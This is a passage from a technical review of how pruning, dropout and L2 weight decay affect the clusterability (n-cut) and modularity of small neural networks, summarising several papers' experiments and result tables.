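| Sum of two clothing labels | 9.88 | 8.64 | 10.25 | 9.05 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 512 polynomials | 9.81 | 8.01 | 10.19 | 9.30 | 0.38 | 1.29 |

On MNIST, pruning lowered the n-cut by 1.14. The n-cut of the shuffles fell by 0.98, so about 86% of the drop comes from sparsity and the distribution of weights, and the remaining 0.16 comes from how the weights are arranged. The crossing share fell from 0.84 to 0.74, so about three-quarters of a typical cluster's connection weight still leads out of it. On Fashion-MNIST, 88% of the drop also appeared in the shuffles. Pruning also lowered the n-cut of the MLPs trained on unlearnable noise by 0.95, close to the drop in the MNIST shuffles.

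Sparsity lowers the n-cut because chance matters more when each neuron has few connections. Suppose a neuron receives 256 connections of equal strength from a layer divided evenly among 12 clusters. About 21 come from each cluster, so no cluster suits the neuron much better than the others. After random pruning to 90% sparsity, the neuron has about 26 connections, an average of roughly two per cluster. By chance, about two clusters supply four or more, and one or two supply none. Putting each neuron in a cluster that happens to supply many of its connections lowers the n-cut, even though the pruning was random.

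The gap to the shuffles grew on all seven tasks, which is better evidence that pruning favors clusters than the drop in n-cut. It grew most for the polynomials, which share terms that a network could calculate separately. However, the networks also trained for 20 more epochs between the two measurements, and training accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose from 94% to 98%. Clusterability seems to develop with learning, so some of the growth in the gap may come from the extra training. Training a control group for 40 epochs without pruning would separate the two effects.

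Pruning has a much larger effect on MLPs that already have clusters. Filan and colleagues randomly assigned the hidden neurons to ten groups before training and made the initial weights within groups about eight times as large as those between groups. After ordinary training on MNIST, these networks had an n-cut of 8.72, compared with 10.07 for their shuffles. Pruning lowered the n-cut to 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffles, so the gap grew from 1.35 to 3.45. Magnitude pruning should have this effect when the connections between groups are mostly small. Ordinary MLPs start without such groups, so pruning has much less structure to strengthen.

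### Other numbers of clusters and a harder dataset

How much pruning widens the gap in n-cut between networks and their shuffles depends on the number of clusters. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, which used four clusters, the gap grew only from 0.03 to 0.04 on MNIST and shrank from 0.14 to 0.11 on Fashion-MNIST. All ten pruned Fashion-MNIST networks and seven of the ten pruned MNIST networks still had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. These results support the claim that pruned MLPs are more clusterable than their shuffles, but not that pruning reliably widens the gap.

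With two clusters, none of the pruned MNIST or Fashion-MNIST networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. This is probably because the split with the lowest n-cut in these MLPs separates earlier layers from later ones. If all the surviving weights had the same strength, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of 0.34, and the pruned MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 0.33. Shuffling the weights within a layer doesn't change the layer's total weight, so it doesn't change the n-cut of this split. Two clusters are therefore too few to reveal groups that run in parallel through the layers.

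The 2020 paper also includes results for MLPs trained on CIFAR-10 images that were converted to grayscale and shrunk to MNIST size. Before pruning, all ten networks trained without dropout had a higher n-cut than every one of their shuffles, averaging 2.43 against 2.25 for the shuffles. After pruning, the averages were closer, at 2.06 and 2.00. Five of the ten networks still had a higher n-cut than all their shuffles, and only one had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. The networks classified only 42% of test images correctly, so these results may be weak evidence about MLPs that have learned their task well, but they show that pruning an MLP does not always make it more clusterable than its shuffles.

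### Wiring and weight values

An ordinary shuffle of a pruned layer moves the zeros as well as the surviving weights, so it destroys both the pattern of connections between neurons and the arrangement of strong and weak weights within that pattern. To separate the two effects, Filan and colleagues also used a stricter, topology-preserving shuffle that moves only the non-zero weights.

If topology-preserving shuffles have a lower n-cut than ordinary shuffles, pruning has left a clusterable wiring. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than the topology-preserving shuffles, the placement of its weights adds to the effect. Filan and colleagues found both differences in the example networks they plotted. They concluded that pruning removes the right weights to promote clusterability, but that the wiring explains only part of the network's clusterability.

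The results for individual networks in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* are less clear. The table gives averages over ten pruned MLPs per dataset, each trained without dropout and divided into four clusters.

| Dataset | Trained networks | Topology-preserving shuffles | Ordinary shuffles | Networks below all topology-preserving shuffles | Networks below all ordinary shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
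| MNIST | 2.00 | 2.07 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.99 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.06 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

On MNIST, the wiring was less clusterable than random wiring in nine of the ten networks, so their relative clusterability came entirely from the placement of the weights. On Fashion-MNIST, the wiring was more clusterable than random in eight of the ten, but every network had some topology-preserving shuffles that were at least as clusterable as the network itself. The wiring seems to matter more on Fashion-MNIST, and the evidence that placement adds anything is weak. The wiring effect is much stronger in networks also trained with dropout, where it accounts for about two-thirds of the gap on MNIST.

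The p-values behind the last two columns may also be less precise than they look. The 2020 paper reports 320 shuffles of each kind per network, but its p-values imply that the number of shuffles matching or beating the trained network was always a multiple of ten. This would happen if the software had made 32 different shuffles and counted each one ten times. In that case, a network that beat every shuffle would have a p-value of about 0.03 instead of 0.003. The averages would change little, but results for single networks would be much weaker evidence.

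### CNNs

In small CNNs, pruning lowers the n-cut but makes the networks less clusterable than their shuffles. The table covers networks trained without dropout or a penalty, with five runs per row.

| Network and dataset | N-cut before pruning | N-cut after | Shuffles before | Shuffles after | Runs with p < 0.02 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, MNIST | 10.69 | 10.46 | 10.67 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
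| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 10.64 | 10.38 | 10.67 | 10.06 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 8.19 | 8.13 | 3.82 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut of the small MNIST CNNs by 0.23 and that of their shuffles by 0.64. Pruning leaves a CNN's graph less sparse than an MLP's, because each edge between two channels combines nine weights and disappears only if all nine are removed. If pruning removed 90% of the weights at random, only about 39% of the edges would disappear. This helps explain why the shuffles' n-cut fell less than in MLPs, but not why the trained networks' n-cut fell less than the shuffles'.

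A possible explanation is that pruning concentrates the surviving weight in a few channels. The software ranks all the weights in a layer together, so a channel with mostly small weights can lose most of its connections while a channel with large weights keeps nearly all of them. The channels with large weights would then act as hubs, which could also explain the VGG results. Shuffling the weights while preserving each channel's total connection weight would test this. The explanation would also need to account for the MLPs, where pruning could create hubs too but the gap usually moves in the opposite direction.

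The reversal occurred even on tasks that favor parallel processing. Filan and colleagues trained small CNNs to add the labels of two images, with each image in its own input channel. With clothing images, three of the five networks were more clusterable than all their shuffles before pruning, but none were afterward. The reversal also occurred in small CNNs that started with clusters because their initial weights favored connections within groups. All of these networks were more clusterable than their shuffles before pruning, but afterward those trained on MNIST had an average n-cut of 10.15, compared with 10.00 for their shuffles.

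Pruning 90% of the weights in the VGG networks lowered the n-cut by only 0.06, which suggests that the removed weights were a small part of the total connection weight. The networks remained far less clusterable than their shuffles. The only pruned VGGs with a lower n-cut than all their shuffles had been trained with dropout.

### Pruning as far as accuracy allows

Pruning to a fixed target of 90% may leave many connections that a network doesn't need. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) pruned MLPs until their accuracy began to fall. They used tasks with a known structure, so they could check whether the network's modules matched the parts of the task. They trained all the networks with a small L2 penalty, so the results don't isolate the effect of pruning.

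Patil and colleagues' simplest task has four binary inputs and four binary outputs. Two outputs depend only on the first two inputs, and the other two depend only on the last two. To measure how strongly an input connects to an output, they multiplied the absolute weights along each path between them and added up the products. Unlike the n-cut, this measure is unaffected by rescaling neurons, because the changes cancel along every path.

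Before pruning, only networks with one hidden layer had significantly weaker paths between unrelated inputs and outputs than between related ones. In networks with two or three hidden layers, ordinary training did not reliably separate the two halves of the task, even though all the networks solved it perfectly.

The pruning procedure removes a percentage of the smallest weights, retrains the network for as long as it was originally trained, and repeats. When the network can no longer match its original accuracy, the procedure returns to the last version that could, halves the percentage and continues. It stops when it cannot remove another connection. After pruning, the paths between unrelated inputs and outputs were significantly weaker in the deeper networks too.

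Pruning connections alone did not produce the expected structure in tasks where several outputs share an intermediate result. One such task needs only three neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second, but the pruned networks usually used far more than three in the first and two in the second. Patil and colleagues suggest that early pruning taksome connections from every neuron, leaving none with enough to calculate a result that depends on all the inputs. They therefore removed whole neurons first, choosing those whose removal would change the loss least, as estimated from the gradient. Pruning neurons and then connections produced the expected structure.

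To find modules, they grouped neurons in the same layer that lead to similar sets of later neurons. They then merged groups in adjacent layers if most of the connections leaving the first group went to the second, and most of those entering the second came from the first. The threshold for "most" was 90% for the Boolean tasks and 60% for the image tasks.

In one image task, the networks received two MNIST digits side by side and had to name both. In 33 of 36 trials, with networks of different widths and depths, pruning produced two completely separate modules, which gives an n-cut of zero. The pruned MLPs that Filan and colleagues trained to add two digits were far from completely separate, with an n-cut of 8.46 for 12 clusters. These values are not directly comparable, but the tasks also differ. Naming two digits is two independent tasks, so a network can separate them completely without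 losing accuracy, whereas adding the digits requires combining information from both.

Pruning seems good at separating parts of a task that are independent, but much less reliable when the parts overlap. Patil and colleagues also trained networks to read images of two digits from 0 to 7, treat the digits as binary numbers and compute three logical functions of their bits. Pruning usually revealed separate modules for the three outputs, but revealed separate modules for the two images only in deeper networks. Neurons in the middle layers often ended up in a single module. In the Boolean tasks, the method also became less successful as the parts shared more inputs and as fewer outputs used each part.

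### Local receptive fields

Pruning can also organize a network's connections without dividing its neurons into groups. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that affects it. By design, each first-layer neuron in a CNN connects only to a small patch of neighboring pixels. An MLP has no such restriction, so any local receptive fields must come from training and pruning.

Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, trained an MLP with three hidden layers on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They used iterative magnitude pruning. In each round, they trained the network, removed the smallest 30% of the remaining weights in each layer, and reset the rest to their values from early in the first round of training. Filan and colleagues' schedule has no such resets.

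To measure locality, Pellegrini and Biroli counted how often each distance and direction occurred between pairs of pixels connected to the same hidden neuron. After pruning, the paired pixels tended to be close together, but random pruning didn't produce this pattern. Many of the best-connected neurons received input from small patches or short lines, similar to the filters CNNs learn. The network's accuracy also rose from less than 9% to more than 12% with 99% of the weights removed, which is low for ImageNet but far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

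The effect of pruning depended on the amount of data. With small fractions of the dataset, pruning no longer improved accuracy, the receptive fields became less local, and the number of connections per neuron resembled that from random pruning. As in the experiments with noise, magnitude pruning produced structure only when training had made the sizes of the weights meaningful.

With the full dataset, some neurons kept many more connections than random pruning would leave. Removing the most connected neurons harmed accuracy much more than removing the least connected ones. Pruning can therefore create important hubs, at least in an MLP, which makes the hub explanation for the small CNNs more plausible.

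*How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (Redman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of pruning a similar MLP with two hidden layers. It estimates the width of each receptive field by fitting a bell-shaped curve to the distances between connected pixels. Random pruning did not produce local receptive fields, so sparsity alone cannot explain them. Removing the smallest weights all at once produced them, but at high sparsity they were wider and noisier than those from iterative pruning. The pruning schedule can therefore affect the network's structure even when the final sparsity is the same.

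Redman and colleagues also trained networks on artificial images that matched the averages and pairwise correlations of the photographs but had no sharp edges. Iterative pruning found no local receptive fields in these networks. They conclude that pruning finds local receptive fields only when the training images have the more complex statistical patterns of natural images. But the networks may also have learned less from the artificial images, and the results with small datasets show that poor learning can remove locality too.

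Their proposed mechanism concerns the total input λ that a hidden neuron receives before the ReLU. They measured its kurtosis across images:

kurtosis(λ) = average of (λ − mean)⁴ / (average of (λ − mean)²)²

Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher for a distribution with more extreme values. A neuron that detects a local feature, such as an edge, tends to have high kurtosis because its input is near its average for most images and far from it for a few. Kurtosis rose over the rounds of iterative pruning but did not rise significantly under random pruning.

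Redman and colleagues then calculated how removing each weight individually would change the kurtosis. On average, removing the weights that the next round pruned made the distribution less Gaussian, while removing the weights that survived longer made it more Gaussian. They argue that this creates a feedback loop, in which pruning makes a neuron's input less Gaussian, which makes its receptive field more local, which makes its input less Gaussian again. The pattern fits this account but doesn't establish that kurtosis causes the locality. It also doesn't confirm their hypothesis that pruning increases kurtosis as much as possible, and they acknowledge that checking every possible choice of weights is infeasible. A more direct test would be to prune weights by their effect on kurtosis instead of their size and see whether local receptive fields still appear.

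Local receptive fields could help lower the n-cut of MLPs, because neighboring pixels would connect to many of the same hidden neurons. But overlapping receptive fields can link each patch of an image to the next, leaving no clear place to cut the network. Measuring both the n-cut and the receptive fields of the same pruned MLPs would show how much of their clusterability comes from the layout of images and how much from separate computations.

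## Does dropout raise or lower clusterability?

Dropout could plausibly raise or lower clusterability. Because a neuron may lose any of its inputs at any training step, it should spread its weight over many of them, and the network should develop backup copies of useful neurons. If those copies are scattered around the network, every neuron that uses them needs connections to all of those places, which should raise the n-cut. On the other hand, randomly dropping inputs makes a neuron's total input less predictable, so a connection to a neuron with little relevant information may hurt more than it helps. Weakening such connections should lower the n-cut.

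These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a neuron can spread its weight over many related neurons and still put little or no weight on unrelated ones. Dropout's effect on clusterability depends largely on whether the backup copies end up in the same cluster.

### MLPs with four clusters

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* gives the first argument as a reason to expect lower clusterability, but reports that dropout raised it. For each of three datasets, the experimenters trained ten MLPs with dropout and ten without, and compared each network with 320 shuffled copies of itself. They applied dropout to every layer except the output. The rate was 0.5 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but 0.2 for CIFAR-10, because the networks failed to learn CIFAR-10 at the higher rate. The table averages the results for individual networks.

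| Dataset | Pruned | N-cut without dropout | N-cut with dropout | Shuffles without | Shuffles with | Networks below all shuffles, without | Networks below all shuffles, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.47 | 2.35 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| MNIST | Yes | 2.00 | 1.84 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 2.18 | 2.15 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
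| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 1.88 | 1.73 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 2.43 | 2.15 | 2.25 | 2.23 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 2.06 | 1.84 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Dropout lowered the average n-cut in all six rows. In five of them, every network trained with dropout had a lower n-cut than every network trained without it. In the sixth, pruned CIFAR-10, one network from each group had an n-cut typical of the other group. This comparison doesn't depend on the shuffles, so it holds even if the software counted each shuffle ten times.

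On CIFAR-10, before pruning, all ten networks trained without dropout had a higher n-cut than every one of their shuffles, while all ten trained with dropout had a lower n-cut than every one of theirs. The shuffles had almost the same n-cut in both groups, so nearly all of the difference between the groups comes from how the weights are arranged. Both groups classified 42% of test images correctly, so better performance can't explain the difference. On Fashion-MNIST, dropout made pruned networks more clusterable while lowering their test accuracy from 89% to 87%.

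On MNIST before pruning, dropout lowers n-cut by 0.21. It also lowers the n-cut of the shuffled networks by 0.12, so that much of the drop comes from a change in the distribution of weights. After pruning, dropout lowers n-cut by 0.16 but doesn't change the n-cut of the shuffled networks, so the whole drop comes from how the weights are arranged.

The result holds for other numbers of clusters, as long as there are more than two. Dropout increased the number of pruned CIFAR-10 networks that were more clusterable than all their shuffles from one to nine with seven clusters, and from two to ten with ten clusters. For pruned MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, dropout lowered the crossing share by about four or five percentage points whether the networks were divided into 4, 7, 10 or 12 clusters. With two clusters, it made almost no difference on these datasets.

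Dropout can make a network much less accurate while lowering its n-cut. The 2020 paper also used images of vertical lines, which the network had to count, and various mixtures of lines, digits and photographs. Dropout lowered the n-cut of pruned networks on all of these datasets, and the n-cut fell most on the two where test accuracy also fell most. On the lines alone, the n-cut fell from 1.60 to 1.14 and test accuracy from 100% to 31%. On a mixture of lines and digits, the n-cut fell from 1.76 to 1.27 and test accuracy from 99% to 64%.

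### Twelve clusters and the interaction with pruning

Filan and colleagues repeated the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST comparison with 12 clusters, five networks per condition and 50 shuffles per network. Every network in the table below had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles, so only the sizes of the differences are informative. The gap is again the average n-cut of the shuffles minus that of the trained networks.

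| Dataset | Pruned | N-cut without dropout | N-cut with dropout | Gap without | Gap with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 10.02 | 9.97 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| MNIST | Yes | 8.88 | 8.35 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 9.88 | 9.70 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 8.69 | 8.11 | 0.35 | 1.02 |

On MNIST, pruning roughly tripled the effect of dropout on the gap between the n-cuts of the trained networks and their shuffles, from 0.19 to 0.59. On Fashion-MNIST, the effect roughly quadrupled. The raw n-cut exaggerates this interaction on MNIST, where dropout lowered it by 0.05 before pruning and 0.53 after, about a tenfold difference. Before pruning, dropout also raised the n-cut of the shuffles by about 0.13, probably by making the weights more even in size, and this hid most of its effect on how the weights were arranged.

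With four clusters, the interaction between dropout and pruning is less consistent. Dropout lowered the n-cut of MNIST networks by slightly more before pruning (0.21) than after (0.16). Its effect on the gap still grew with pruning on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but shrank on CIFAR-10, where dropout had already made the least clusterable networks clusterable before pruning.

The topology-preserving shuffles, which keep a pruned network's wiring, help explain why dropout and pruning reinforce each other. With four clusters, these shuffles had the following average n-cuts:

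| Dataset | Without dropout | With dropout | Ordinary shuffles, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.07 | 1.91 | 2.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.94 | 1.79 | 1.99–2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.02 | 1.87 | 2.00 |

On all three datasets, dropout lowered the n-cut of the wiring by about 0.15, about as much as it lowered the n-cut of the pruned MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks themselves. So dropout seems to make pruned MLPs more clusterable mainly by changing which connections survive. On MNIST, the wiring was slightly less clusterable than random wiring after pruning without dropout, but clearly more clusterable than random after pruning with it.

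The simplest explanation is that dropout makes the connections between groups small, and magnitude pruning then deletes them. But the low training accuracy of the pruned networks suggests that dropout was still on during pruning, so it may instead have affected how the networks reorganized as they lost connections. Turning dropout off when pruning starts, or turning it on only then, would distinguish these explanations. Training unpruned networks for the extra 20 epochs would also help, since dropout had twice as long to act on the pruned ones.

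Rescaling is less of a worry here than in comparisons involving an L2 penalty. Rescaling a neuron leaves the network's output unchanged even when dropout silences some neurons, so dropout doesn't directly favor one scaling over another, though it could indirectly through the optimizer.

Dropout also raises clusterability only if the network can still learn. In the memorization experiment, dropout mostly prevented learning and made networks less likely to be more clusterable than all their shuffles.

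### CNNs

The effect of dropout is much less reliable in CNNs. Filan and colleagues trained five networks per condition, again with 12 clusters.

| Network and dataset | Pruned | N-cut without dropout | N-cut with dropout | Shuffles without | Shuffles with | Runs with p < 0.02, without | Runs with p < 0.02, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, MNIST | No | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.67 | 10.70 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
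| Small CNN, MNIST | Yes | 10.46 | 10.27 | 10.03 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | No | 10.64 | 10.62 | 10.67 | 10.65 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10.38 | 9.97 | 10.06 | 9.95 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | No | 8.19 | 8.84 | 3.82 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 8.13 | 6.34 | 3.60 | 7.98 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In the small CNNs, dropout had almost no effect on clusterability before pruning. After pruning, it lowered the n-cut by 0.20 on MNIST and 0.40 on Fashion-MNIST. This reduced the disadvantage that pruning had created, but no network became more clusterable than all its shuffles.

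The small CNNs may have been a weak test of dropout's effect on clusterability. Their convolutional layers used a dropout rate of 0.25, half the rate in the MLPs. Their fully connected layers used 0.5, but those layers are not part of the graph. Ordinary dropout also zeroes individual activations, so a channel that loses its output at one position in the image can still pass on similar information from neighboring positions. If the small CNNs used this kind of dropout, it would have disturbed a channel much less than it disturbs an MLP neuron. Dropping whole channels would be closer to the MLP experiment.

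In the VGGs, the direction of the effect depends on pruning. Before pruning, dropout raised the n-cut to 8.84, above the range for untrained networks (8.45 to 8.63). It also more than doubled the n-cut of the shuffles, which suggests it made the connection weights far more even. This fits the idea that VGGs trained without dropout concentrate their weight in a few hub channels. Dropout would discourage this because relying on a few channels is risky when any of them can lose activations.

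Pruning then lowered the n-cut of the dropout-trained VGGs by 2.50, but lowered the n-cut of their shuffles by only 0.31, so almost 90% of the drop came from which connections pruning removed. In the MNIST MLPs without dropout, a similar share came from sparsity and the distribution of weights instead. The crossing share of the VGGs fell from 0.74 to 0.53. Their test accuracy after pruning was 90.5%, compared with 90.9% without dropout. Adding an L2 penalty to dropout gave similar results. The pruned networks had an n-cut of 6.14, compared with 7.99 for their shuffles, and four of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all of their own shuffles.

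Among these VGGs, only those with both dropout and pruning were reliably more clusterable than their shuffles, so an engineer can't assume that adding dropout to a CNN will make it more clusterable. The combination isn't always necessary, because the public VGG-16 and VGG-19 trained on ImageNet were more clusterable than all their shuffles without this pruning procedure.

### Near-copies of neurons

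In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) also tested the effect of dropout, but they defined a cluster as a group of neurons within a layer that behave alike, regardless of how strongly they connect to other neurons. They too expected dropout to reduce modularity by spreading functions over many neurons and found that it increased modularity instead.

The experiment used 270 MLPs trained on MNIST without pruning, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. It covered 30 regularization settings with nine runs each: 14 dropout rates from 5% to 70%, nine L2 penalties and seven L1 penalties. The analysis excluded 21 networks with test accuracy below 80%, all trained under extreme regularization, and used 500 untrained networks for reference. Using 14 dropout rates makes this a much finer test of dropout than comparing a single rate with no dropout.

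They scored the similarity of each pair of neurons in four ways:

| Measure | Two neurons are similar if | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | their activations vary together across images | Upstream |
| Input sensitivity | changes to the same pixels affect both | Upstream |
| Output sensitivity | changes to either one affect the same outputs | Downstream |
| Loss Hessian | the effect of one on the loss depends on the other | Downstream |

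Each measure also had a normalized version, which prevents a few highly active neurons from dominating, so there were eight in total. For each one, an algorithm searched for the clusters with the highest modularity, the score that Liu used for rare-word neurons:

Q = Σ (e_c − a_c²)

Here e_c is the fraction of the layer's total similarity that lies between members of cluster c, and a_c is the fraction attached to its members, including their similarity to neurons in other clusters. The a_c² term is the fraction expected within cluster c by chance. The algorithm chooses the number of clusters itself.

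Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did. The effect was clearest with the upstream measures and stronger in the first hidden layer than in the second. The number of clusters hardly changed, so Lange and colleagues concluded that the neurons in each cluster had become near-copies, perhaps so that one can replace another that drops out. They add that this redundancy has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module.

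A small example shows how copying raises Q. Suppose a layer has four neurons in two pairs, with a similarity of 0.3 within each pair and 0.1 between neurons in different pairs. Similarity within pairs makes up 60% of the total, compared with 50% expected by chance, so Q is 0.10. If the members of each pair become near-copies, with a similarity of 0.9, Q rises to 0.32, even though there are still two clusters and they are no more independent of each other than before.

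Lange and colleagues suggest that redundancy may also explain the lower n-cuts of dropout networks. But copying neurons doesn't by itself lower the n-cut. In the tiny network with two parallel pathways, we can replace each hidden neuron with two identical copies and halve their outgoing weights so that the outputs stay the same. The connection weight between the pathways rises from 0.4 to 0.6, but the volume of each pathway rises from 4.4 to 6.6, so the n-cut is still 0.18.

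Redundancy could lower the n-cut indirectly. If the 256 neurons in a layer form 26 groups of near-copies, the layer has only about 26 distinct patterns of connections, so chance imbalances between clusters matter more, as in a sparse network. Shuffling the weights would break up the copies and remove this effect, so the effect would look like relative clusterability. A straightforward test would be to check whether near-copies fall in the same n-cut cluster, but nobody seems to have done this.

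The eight similarity measures also grouped neurons differently. Lange and colleagues compared the clusters that different measures found in the same layer of the same network, using a score near 0 for unrelated groupings and near 1 when one grouping predicts the other. Upstream measures usually agreed with each other, as did downstream measures, but the two families agreed little. Training reduced this split only slightly. Much of the agreement among downstream measures existed before training, whereas upstream measures agreed only after training.

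Dropout mainly produced clearer groups of neurons that respond to the same image features. These are mostly not the groups that influence the same outputs, so the dropout result is less useful for finding the neurons behind a particular output.

### Other evidence on dropout

Two other studies support the claim that dropout creates redundancy, though neither measures clusterability. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) trained small networks on logic-gate tasks with dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and found that redundant information in the hidden layers increased significantly with the rate. *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (2024) compared pairs of MNIST classifiers that differed only in whether they used dropout at a rate of 0.5. Dropout increased the total correlation,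 a measure of statistical dependence among a set of neurons, in the later layers but slightly reduced it in the first hidden layer.

The first-layer result and the finding that dropout raised Q most in that layer can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Total correlation measures the overall dependence among neurons, while Q measures how much of their similarity is concentrated within groups, so a layer could have less dependence overall but clearer groups. Still, the first-layer result is a reason not to treat redundancy as a single quantity that dropout increases everywhere.

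*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) also found that dropout had opposite effects on output and input neurons. Networks trained with dropout scored 100% on a geometric matching test of how unambiguously output neurons represent their classes, while those trained without it scored 38%, despite nearly identical task performance. The paper suggests that this is because dropout gives output neurons for similar classes similar incoming weights. A decoder recovered input neurons' positions in the image better from networks trained without dropout (R² of 0.84, against 0.70 with dropout).

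Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) ran the closest later test of connectivity, using a different kind of noise from dropout, in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. In MLPs learning four independent functions, separate groups of connections formed when the noise grew with a neuron's activity, as dropout noise does, but not when its size was constant. This makes the earlier MLP results more credible but does not replicate them. The direct evidence that dropout lowers the n-cut still comes from two papers in the same line of work, both on small image classifiers and artificial tasks.

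## Does weight decay raise or lower clusterability?

In the available results, weight decay raises clusterability in some cases and lowers it in others, depending on the architecture, the task and whether the network is pruned. These results are also for a particular kind of weight decay, an L2 penalty of strength 5 × 10⁻⁵ that Filan and colleagues used with Adam. There seem to be no published n-cuts for networks trained with AdamW, which is now common for large models.

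### Two update rules

Adam and AdamW both keep two running averages for each weight: m, the average of its recent gradients g, and v, the average of their squares. Leaving out some minor corrections, Loshchilov and Hutter give these update rules:

Adam with an L2 penalty: g = ∇f(θ) + λ′θ, then θ ← θ − αm/(√v + ε)

AdamW: g = ∇f(θ), then θ ← θ − αm/(√v + ε) − λθ

The constant ε only prevents division by zero. With the L2 penalty, Adam also divides the pull toward zero by √v. If a weight's gradients have a typical size s, much larger than the penalty's pull, each step removes roughly a fraction αλ′/s of the weight. At Filan and colleagues' learning rate of 0.001, a weight with s = 0.001 loses about 0.005% per step, while a weight with s = 0.00001 loses about 0.5%. Under AdamW, both would lose the same fraction.

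The difference is largest for weights that don't affect the loss, such as those from a corner pixel that is black in every image, or those of a neuron that has stopped firing. The gradient then comes only from the penalty, so m/√v is close to 1 or −1 however weak the penalty is, and the weight moves toward zero by almost the full learning rate at each step. A weight of 0.05 would nearly vanish within about a hundred steps, a fraction of one pass through MNIST. AdamW with the same learning rate and a typical weight decay of 0.1 would need about 6,900 steps to halve it.

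So an L2 penalty under Adam affects unused weights much as an L1 penalty would, and probably leaves a network's weights more uneven in size than AdamW does. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) supports this for long training runs. In its analysis, the size at which weights settle depends on the size of their gradients under Adam with an L2 penalty, but not under AdamW. Uneven weights are enough to lower the n-cut, so AdamW could easily give different results from the ones below.

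### MLPs

The table compares networks trained with the L2 penalty to those trained without regularization, with five runs per condition and 12 clusters. A negative gap means the trained networks are less clusterable than their shuffled versions.

| Network and task | Pruned | N-cut without L2 | N-cut with L2 | Shuffles with L2 | Gap without L2 | Gap with L2 | Runs with p < 0.02, with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
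| MLP, MNIST | No | 10.02 | 9.64 | 9.39 | 0.14 | −0.25 | 1 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Yes | 8.88 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 3 of 5 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | No | 9.88 | 9.47 | 9.19 | 0.20 | −0.28 | 0 of 5 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 8.69 | 8.52 | 8.75 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 3 of 5 |
| MLP, 512 polynomials | No | 9.81 | 8.12 | 9.87 | 0.38 | 1.75 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, 512 polynomials | Yes | 8.01 | 8.44 | 9.80 | 1.29 | 1.36 | 5 of 5 |
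| Small CNN, MNIST | No | 10.69 | 8.05 | 10.25 | −0.01 | 2.20 | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Yes | 10.46 | 10.75 | 9.76 | −0.43 | −0.99 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | No | 10.64 | 9.30 | 10.58 | 0.03 | 1.28 | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10.38 | 10.45 | 9.98 | −0.32 | −0.47 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | No | 8.19 | 8.55 | 2.10 | −4.37 | −6.44 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 8.13 | 8.70 | 1.73 | −4.53 | −6.97 | 0 of 5 |

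The L2 penalty lowered the n-cut in seven of the 12 rows, but improved the gap in only four.

In the MNIST MLPs before pruning, weight decay lowered the n-cut by 0.39, but it lowered the n-cut of the same networks with shuffled weights by 0.78. Shuffling keeps the weights' values and changes only their arrangement, so uneven weights account for the whole drop, and the arrangement became less favorable to clusters. The same happened on Fashion-MNIST. An L2 penalty also balances each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and this rescaling may explain part of the change.

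After pruning, the MNIST MLPs trained with L2 had almost the same n-cut as those trained with dropout (8.34 and 8.35), but the gap was 0.26 with L2 and 0.90 with dropout. L2 had mostly changed the distribution of weights, while dropout had changed their arrangement, a difference that can't be seen from the n-cut alone.

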